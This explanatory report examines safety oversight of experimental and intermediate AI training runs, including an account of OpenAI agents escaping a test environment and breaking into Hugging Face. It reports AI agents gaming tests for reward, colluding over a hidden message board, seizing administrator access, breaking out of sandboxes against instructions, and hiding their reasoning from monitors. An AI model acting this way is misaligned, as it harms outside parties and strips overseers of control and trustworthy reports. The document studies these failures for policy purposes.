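# Safety oversight of intermediate and experimental AI training runs

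## How frontier models are trained and when safety duties begin

AI developers test what their models can do, guard the files that contain them and publish accounts of the models' risks. Companies and legislatures have tied much of this safety work to release, when a named model reaches customers. Oversight of training runs covers the period before release, as well as models that never reach customers.

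A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters on data or tasks, using a measurable amount of computation. It produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers carry out many runs to produce a flagship model, their leading named model, and most of the other runs also produce working models.

### One model from start to finish

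The developer Reflection introduced Beam, a model with downloadable weights, in November 2026. Its training is unusually easy to follow because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes most of the stages. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at each step.

Reflection first tested each proposed change of data or method on a "ladder" of much smaller models, from roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. For the unchanged recipe, the team fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the model's prediction error and C is the computation spent, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The exponent b is negative, so error falls towards a floor c as computation grows. To measure the gain from a changed recipe, the team used the curve to find how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error, then divided that by the computation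 actually spent. It treated anything within 5% as noise. Each test required an experimental run, which is a run made to try a method or idea with no plan to release the resulting model. From time to time the team combined the successful changes and trained the next-largest model on the ladder, partly to see how the new recipe affected the later stages of training.

Pretraining came next. In this first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and took just under four weeks on 6,144 processors. It used about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), based on a common rule of thumb of six per active parameter per token. An intermediate stage then increased the amount of text the model could handle at once to a million tokens.

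Post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Reflection split this work between two "experts" that it trained separately, one for agentic tasks such as programming and web search, and the other for alignment, which includes refusing harmful requests. Each expert was trained briefly on worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For the agentic expert, this took four weeks on about 10,500 processors, at least 1.7 times the processor time of pretraining. A final stage trained one model to reproduce the skills of both experts. Until then, the agentic expert was a capable model without the alignment expert's training in refusals.

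Reflection saved checkpoints throughout training. A checkpoint is a copy of a model partway through training, and it can be run, tested, copied or stolen like a finished model. A checkpoint from 79% of the way through the agentic run solved 35% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, on a single attempt, and the final checkpoint solved 41%. The model also improved at a skill it wasn't being trained on, which a developer looking only at the list of training tasks would not have predicted. The tasks included no web searching from 27% to 83% of the way through the run, yet scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 in that period.

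### Why one project leaves many models

A released model is often one of the checkpoints saved during training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared their files with the released versions. OLMo 2 1B Instruct was identical to the checkpoint saved at step 2,000 of its final stage, and the 13B version to the one saved at step 360. Checkpoints can also be closely spaced. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 from only the first 36,000 steps of the small OLMo 2 model.

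The last checkpoint is also not always the best at everything. On a benchmark of practical how-to instructions, *How2Everything* (2026) scored that same small model at 1.59 after pretraining, 6.39 after the intermediate stage and 5.96 after post-training. The final drop is slight and the model is weak, but the earlier jump is harder to dismiss, and it happened between two checkpoints that no customer would have noticed.

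Branching further increases the number of copies. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three model families built from one pretrained model: one that reasons at length, one that answers directly and one for research on reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they ran the intermediate stage of training twice in parallel and merged the results, then tried four settings side by side in the first stage of post-training. After releasing the model, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

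The Allen Institute publishes all this as a matter of principle. Commercial developers seldom do, so the best evidence for them is how they spend their money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models never released, in proportions nobody outside the companies knows. Experiments use processors less efficiently than final runs, so their share of actual computation is probably smaller than their share of spending. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to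 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models from Elon Musk's company xAI, only a handful of which the public could have named.

### Four possible triggers

A trigger is the event or measurement that makes a safety duty apply. Four candidates recur in policies and laws.

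| Trigger | Where it falls on the timeline | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Before the first step of a run, when the developer knows the planned size but can only forecast ability | Runs smaller than the rule specifies |
| Measured capability | Whenever someone tests a checkpoint or a finished model and the score crosses a line | Any model that nobody has tested |
| Internal deployment | When people or AI systems inside the company begin using the model for work such as coding or research | Models that exist only as experiments |
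| Public release | When customers or the public gain access | Everything earlier, and every model kept in-house |

A rule that applies from the start of training needs a way to exclude trivial runs. In Reflection's ladder, the team found that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little useful signal even as experiments. Usually, the rule applies only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation such as 10^25 FLOP. Someone also has to decide whether extending an existing run, as with Olmo 3.1's three additional weeks, counts as a new start.

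Measured capability depends on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattack, biology and automated AI research. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's own policy. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments, almost four weeks before customers got the model. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI interprets this as substitution. The data cover only one week at one company, but one would expect researchers to move hardware to unrestricted models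 when a particular model is restricted.

OpenAI also attached a duty to internal deployment. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. Anthropic had already introduced a similar check for Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review before wider use by agents inside the company. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use. A day of testing is too short to reproduce what an agent does over long tasks on a live network, so developers still need to monitor a model after it passes such a review.

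### What can go wrong before release

The case against using public release as the trigger for safety duties predates all of these events. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in January 2025, starts by contrasting powerful AI models with ordinary products. Testing cars for crash safety and toys for choking hazards before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm the public before its developer releases it, so it is more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, for which society demands precautions long before deployment.

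The most obvious danger is theft. A company can stop misuse by customers by withdrawing a model from sale, and misuse by staff by ending internal use, but somebody could still steal the weights. METR therefore regards training as much less reversible than deployment, since the risk of theft lasts for as long as the company holds a capable model without strong security. Unreleased models may even be better targets than public ones. AI Frontiers notes that a rival who steals the internal model catches up with the company, while one who waits to steal the public version stays behind.

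A model can also do harm during training or testing. In a mild form of this, models sometimes earn rewards during reinforcement learning by altering the tests or writing in the expected answers. While training Beam, Reflection had to keep updating its rules for detecting such tricks as the model found new ones. METR was concerned about more serious conduct, such as sabotaging research or copying weights to outside machines. This was largely conjecture in January 2025, but it became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

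Employees may also use a powerful model for their own ends, and testing it only after internal use has begun is too late to prevent this. A flawed model may also help to build its successor. In the most alarming scenario, AI systems write the code and run the experiments for the next generation and pass on a hidden fault. Using models to help train their successors is already routine. Reflection used an earlier version of its own model to produce the first training examples for Beam's agentic expert, then filtered them for correctness and quality. Such a filter removes wrong answers, but it is less clear whether it would remove a subtle bias.

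METR considered testing before release probably necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure existing weights before building anything stronger, and disclose how they make these decisions. Its argument applies only to powerful models, so it gives no reason to worry about a 300-million-parameter model in a scaling ladder. METR did not specify how powerful a model must be to raise these concerns.

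### Experiments and internal tools

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives three reasons to doubt that internal models differ from public ones only in where they are deployed. If that were the only difference, tests at release might still reveal most of what outsiders need to know.

AI systems used inside a company vary in their safeguards, in who has access to them, and in how they are used. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's copy would get, such as writing to the company's code or launching training runs. An employee with access to a model's standing instructions could edit them to make it serve that employee's interests. Internal uses range from answering questions to doing the work of whole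 research teams.

Stix and colleagues called much of this speculative because companies disclosed so little. OpenAI has since disclosed some of it, reporting that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI's account of Astra gives less support to the expectation that safeguards would be weaker inside the company, because it describes the monitoring of customers' use as parallel to a system it already ran internally.

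An internally deployed model is different from an experimental run, although discussions often treat them as the same. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Read literally, that could include a checkpoint on a shared server that any researcher may load. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a deployed system is already performing tasks and generating value, while a tool that exists but is not yet operational is still in development. This definition excludes Reflection's ladder models and half-trained checkpoints, and would also exclude the agentic expert unless someone had put it to work.

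The difference matters because some of the harms do not depend on internal deployment. A thief needs only the model file, and a model still in training can cause harm if it has a task, some tools and a gap in its confinement. A rule that begins with internal deployment can cover staff misuse and the building of successors without addressing either of those dangers. Companies can voluntarily go further, as OpenAI did when it paused a large training run. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

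The boundary also moves. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand. A researcher might train a model to test an idea, find it useful for debugging and share it with colleagues, without anyone having to record any of these steps.

Suppose a company trains a model to try out a new method, with no intention of releasing it, and finds that the model performs as well as the flagship the company began selling a few months earlier. The flagship went through safety tests, security checks and public disclosure before customers could use it. The experimental model's weights would be worth about as much to a thief as the flagship's. Which of the company's duties for the flagship also apply to the experimental model?

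## OpenAI's unreleased research model and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a research model that it did not plan to release. The company later described it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to customers. In July, while OpenAI was testing both models' hacking ability, agents running mostly on the unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to pass the test.

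The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine the model's earlier training or check the claims in OpenAI's report. Most of what follows about the model's origins and safeguards therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

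### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few staff used it, for internal research. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning for this and several other research models began in May and June. The model was therefore in post-training, well past a small trial on a scaling ladder. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably running on checkpoints from an ongoing project.

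OpenAI did not specify whether "comparable in scale" referred to the number of parameters or to the computation spent on training. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the model as "even more capable" than Sol. But the August report contains no test scores for the model and no rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead of Sol it was.

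The July statement also called the model "pre-release". A week later OpenAI corrected this, saying it was an internal prototype that the company had never intended to release. The correction matters because such a prototype might never have gone through OpenAI's pre-launch tests, which a pre-release model would eventually have reached.

OpenAI was testing the prototype anyway, using a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI described this as routine testing to measure the model's underlying cyber capabilities. Agents running on the research model were taking the test by 26 June.

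### From the first warnings to the August report

The first signs of trouble appeared during training. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, but others found these notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had accessed the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

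On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the volume of agent activity crashed the server. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access, so they rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or what it implied.

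| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations, and agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect its agents to the intrusion |
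| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its involvement publicly |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that agents also entered four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself when software that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models on its platform. OpenAI later established that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

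OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the compromise began, and concerned suspicious activity inside its network. By then agents were also attacking the company's research infrastructure. Some of them ran on another model that OpenAI did not intend to release, a version of the forthcoming flagship Astra with different post-training. These agents found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

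Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped and that its weights were locked away, but on 29 July they shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. A company can hardly apply a safety rule to every checkpoint if, even during an emergency, it does not know which ones are running.

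The four accounts on other services were a smaller matter. The agents had found login details already exposed online. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also acknowledged that agents had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations.

### Protections in products and in the test

OpenAI tested both models without most of the protections that surround its products.

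| Protection | In OpenAI's products | For both models in the July evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that detect and block dangerous cyber requests | On in standard customer products | Off, so that the test could measure full ability |
| Standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harm | Included in Codex, the company's coding agent | Replaced by lighter, generic instructions |
| Auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen | Available and recommended in Codex | Absent |

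OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Before the incident, these covered many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The isolated environment was therefore the main barrier between the agents and the outside world.

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its production protections would have made a difference. It concluded that the filters would have flagged the models' responses as unsafe, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. The instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

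These are OpenAI's own findings, and it calls some of them preliminary. The filter result is less impressive than it sounds because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. A filter against hacking would flag honest attempts as well as dishonest ones, so a test run behind it would measure very little. The effect of the instructions is more interesting because telling a model to stay within bounds does not forbid the assigned task. OpenAI could perhaps have kept that protection and still learned most of what it wanted to know.

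OpenAI also claims that its monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This refers to the monitoring system it had by late August, which it had expanded in response to the incident. An alert alone might not have prevented the breach, since the staff who received one in June let the evaluation continue.

When Hugging Face staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the filters in the providers' product safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights.

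### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised that its research infrastructure would run high-risk code from models inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. These workloads may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a restricted store of cached pages. The company is also reducing outbound connections from its research clusters, adding sensors and decoys, and using its own models to search for weaknesses.

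OpenAI committed to measuring misalignment in its most capable models wherever they run, including "intermediate or experimental checkpoints" used only for research. Its alignment evaluations will also cover unreleased models that are used inside the company or as teachers for other models. During reinforcement learning, staff will use set thresholds to decide whether to contain a model immediately, correct it during the run or wait until the next one. OpenAI also plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. It extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training runs and evaluations, under a rule that depends on a model's capability.

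OpenAI promised to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The most serious alerts will page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it.

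In August, OpenAI was still developing parts of the plan, including a tool for halting evaluations across the company, which it listed under "Changes made", and a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly because of the incident and partly because of Astra's capabilities.

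### Missing duties or failed containment?

The incident may have exposed a gap left by safety duties tied to release, and OpenAI's own diagnosis gives this reading some support. The company acknowledged that it had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all internal evaluations. It had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding and given less attention to research work.

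The misconduct also developed during training, when an earlier check might have found it. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed one of the runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed the infrastructure around them as training went on, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication had also increased. In some cases the agents earned rewards for this behaviour, which strengthened it. OpenAI had no plans to launch the model, so no release review would have prompted it to look sooner.

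The opposing reading is that containment failed and that more evaluation requirements would not have prevented it. OpenAI was already running the kind of test that an evaluation rule would require, and the attack happened during that test. ExploitGym also gave agents a motive to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. More testing of the same kind, in the same environment, would have given agents more opportunities to break out.

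GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement suggests that the research model's unreleased status does not explain the whole incident. Agents running on Sol, which had already been released, repeated one of the attacks, executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The research model did most of the damage, but Sol's weights were also unsafe to run without the protections around the product. A rule that covered only unreleased models would not have applied to Sol.

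Another internal OpenAI model shows that a fixed set of tests can guarantee little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, describes a general-purpose model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to it. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

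The company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access several weeks before it published the account. The useful safeguards in this case were restricted access and the company's willingness to pause it.

Containment alone is also not enough. OpenAI had tested the environment that failed in July, but the agents escaped by combining unknown flaws. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

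The gap was mainly in monitoring, containment and authority to stop a run, and much less in testing for dangerous capabilities. Duties to monitor, contain and stop runs could apply to any sufficiently capable model wherever it runs, whether or not a launch is planned, and they might well have helped in July. But people at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and bringing a model under a rule does not ensure that anyone acts on what they see.

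### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on the difference between products and experiments, accusing OpenAI of protecting its released models while it "deliberately omits or removes these protections" in experiments and training. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of strict control.

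According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These totals show little about how serious the incidents were, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details. The state also contends that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the July loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. But in its technical report, OpenAI traces the discovery to its own alert on 19 July and to the contact with Hugging Face that followed.

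The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither depends on whether a company has released the product. Both address harm or danger after it has arisen, while newer statutes such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report AI incidents. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, restitution, any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, the penalties are probably less of a threat to OpenAI than the orders and the claim on profits.

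In the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports and to the stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a good argument for common rules, but it does not refute the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

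## Anthropic's internal models compared with its public ones

OpenAI's research model was a single case, for which it published no test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better documentation of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR staff worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

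The comparison between Anthropic's internal and public models is a by-product of a chart METR made while studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The chart plotted the scores of successive models, including some that Anthropic had not released, to measure how fast they were improving. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

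Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models. The models' scores therefore come from Anthropic's own data.

### How the index works

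The chart uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one score per model. A simple average would not work, because old tests become too easy and an old model may have few tests in common with a new one. The index relies instead on item response theory, a statistical method familiar from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on a single scale. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is

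1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50% on it. Because every test has a place on the scale, an analyst can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it happens to have taken.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer. Few results link the internal tests to Epoch's public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the scores Epoch publishes. The points have no natural meaning, so a five-point lead does not mean a model is 5% more capable. The only way to judge the size of that lead is to look at how long Anthropic usually takes to gain five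 points.

METR fitted one straight line to the scores before 7 October 2025 and another to those after it. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and have risen by about 29 a year since, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese technology press report on the study. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

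### Which snapshots METR plotted

In *If it's not safe for the public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Brinton notes that METR dated each internal snapshot, or checkpoint, by "the date most Anthropic employees could use them". The 2026 snapshots include an early version of Mythos Preview, from late February, and others that METR called Model 2, Model 3 Early and Model 4. 新智元 reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

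At least one of these models was an early version of a flagship that Anthropic later released. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) identified the snapshot it had tested as Model 3 Early. METR recorded its observations on 23 September and judged the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 47 days after those observations and four days after METR's larger study had presented Model 3 as unreleased. Employees may have had the snapshot for more than 47 days before the release, since METR's observations do not show when it was first used.

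### The gap in points and months

Brinton calculated the daily gap between the best internal model and the best public one from late February to late September, when Model 4 arrived. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for a temporary rollback of Fable, a public model. Another variant of the calculation gave an average of 4.5.

The scores METR published for the end of this period are consistent with Brinton's average. Model 4 scored 178.6, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, both public by the time the study appeared. Its lead was therefore 4.1 points over one and 6.1 over the other, and Brinton's average falls between the two. These scores confirm the size of the gap at one moment and make the average plausible, but they don't establish it for the whole seven months.

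dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, read much smaller gaps from the same chart. Model 2 and Model 3 Early were only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. dprkay took the shared dates to mean that each pair came from one pretrained model, which is a guess. The two readings can both be right. The internal lead shrinks when Anthropic releases a strong model and grows when employees get the next one, so an average over many days can be much larger than the gap on a release date.

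Dividing each gap by the yearly rise in scores converts it into months.

| Comparison | Gap in AECI points | Months at 29 points a year | Months at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinton's average, late February to late September | 5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Model 4 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Model 4 and Mythos 5.1 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| dprkay's pairs with shared dates | 1.6–1.7 | 0.7 | 1.3–1.4 |

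If METR's central estimate is correct, the 29-point rate is the right one for 2026, and it puts the average gap at about two months. That is fairly consistent with the 47 days between METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 and the model's release. Even if the delay stays constant, the internal models' lead grows when progress speeds up. A model two months ahead would have led by 2.5 points at the old pace and leads by nearly 5 at the new one.

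These numbers are all rough. dprkay points out that the error bars are very large and that the apparent pattern might be noise. When METR removed three tests with broken or excessively hard questions, Model 4's score rose by 1.1 points, which is more than a fifth of the average gap. Model 4 also scored above 50% on all 15 tests it took. Under the formula above, this means its ability exceeds the difficulty of every test, so further improvement shows up less and less clearly in the scores.

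The internal snapshots still helped METR determine how the pace of progress had changed. Mythos Preview was such a large advance that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on its scores, asked whether it was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's August risk report had proposed a one-off jump. METR fitted both explanations to models up to Mythos 5, then used them to predict the scores of Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4. The sustained acceleration's predictions were off by 1.9 points and the one-off jump's by 3.9. dprkay found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, of about 1.6 times, also matched the data quite well. Of the four models used to test the predictions, only Opus 5.5 was public on the day METR published.

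### Why the lead matters inside the company

Employees use the internal models to build the next ones. In informal surveys and polls, Anthropic staff reported working about 1.3 to 1.4 times faster with AI in spring 2025, about 5 times faster with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and about 12 times faster with Model 4 in October. These figures are impressions, and METR's estimate that the pace doubled is a much better guide to what the company achieved. One researcher told METR that only ideas and computing power now limited the work, which may explain why the company sped up less than individual employees did. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

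The models may be doing this work with fewer protections than the versions customers use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as warning that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Outsiders also learn about the pace late and in a simplified form. In its public August report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which put the central estimate just below 2 and said the company had plausibly exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's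 early warning threshold.

Some of the delay before release comes from caution. *Beware delaying public deployment* was written when Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public for four months, and it mentions US government action to delay Claude Fable and restrict GPT-5.6. It recommends against delaying public access unless the developer also slows its AI development, because otherwise its internal models get further ahead of its public ones. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require at least 90 days of public deployment before a model could help build its successor.

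These proposals would expose internal models to far more scrutiny. They would also give more people access to dangerous models, a risk that led to some being held back in the first place. They would not cover a model that nobody uses for research work because it is the subject of the experiment.

### Mathematical proofs and Axios's report

The public has also seen some of what unreleased models can do. In autumn 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Anyone with the expertise can check a proof without trusting the company behind it, so these proofs are stronger evidence of ability than scores on internal tests.

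The results establish that both companies have very capable unreleased models, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence of a gap between these models and public ones, and they don't establish how far ahead the unreleased models are in general. To measure a gap, somebody would have to give a public model the same problems, amount of computing and expert help. A "research" version might also be a flagship model with different post-training, or one that customers will have in a few weeks.

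Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely; some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Axios published no test results to support these claims.

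In their replies, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model for more security work. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

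The description "far more powerful" is hard to reconcile with a lead of about two months, but the two accounts do not quite contradict each other. The sources may have meant models newer than Model 4, or abilities that the index measures badly. They may also have been the employees most worried about the models, and so the most willing to talk. The internal debate is probably real, given that two dozen sources were involved, but METR's data are better evidence of the size of the gap, even with the redactions.

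### The experimental runs missing from the chart

METR's method of dating snapshots limits what the chart can show about training, because each internal snapshot is a model that most employees could use. The chart is therefore good evidence that internal deployment happens before public release, but it does not count the experimental runs that reach the level of a flagship. OpenAI's research model, which only a few staff used, would not have qualified for such a chart.

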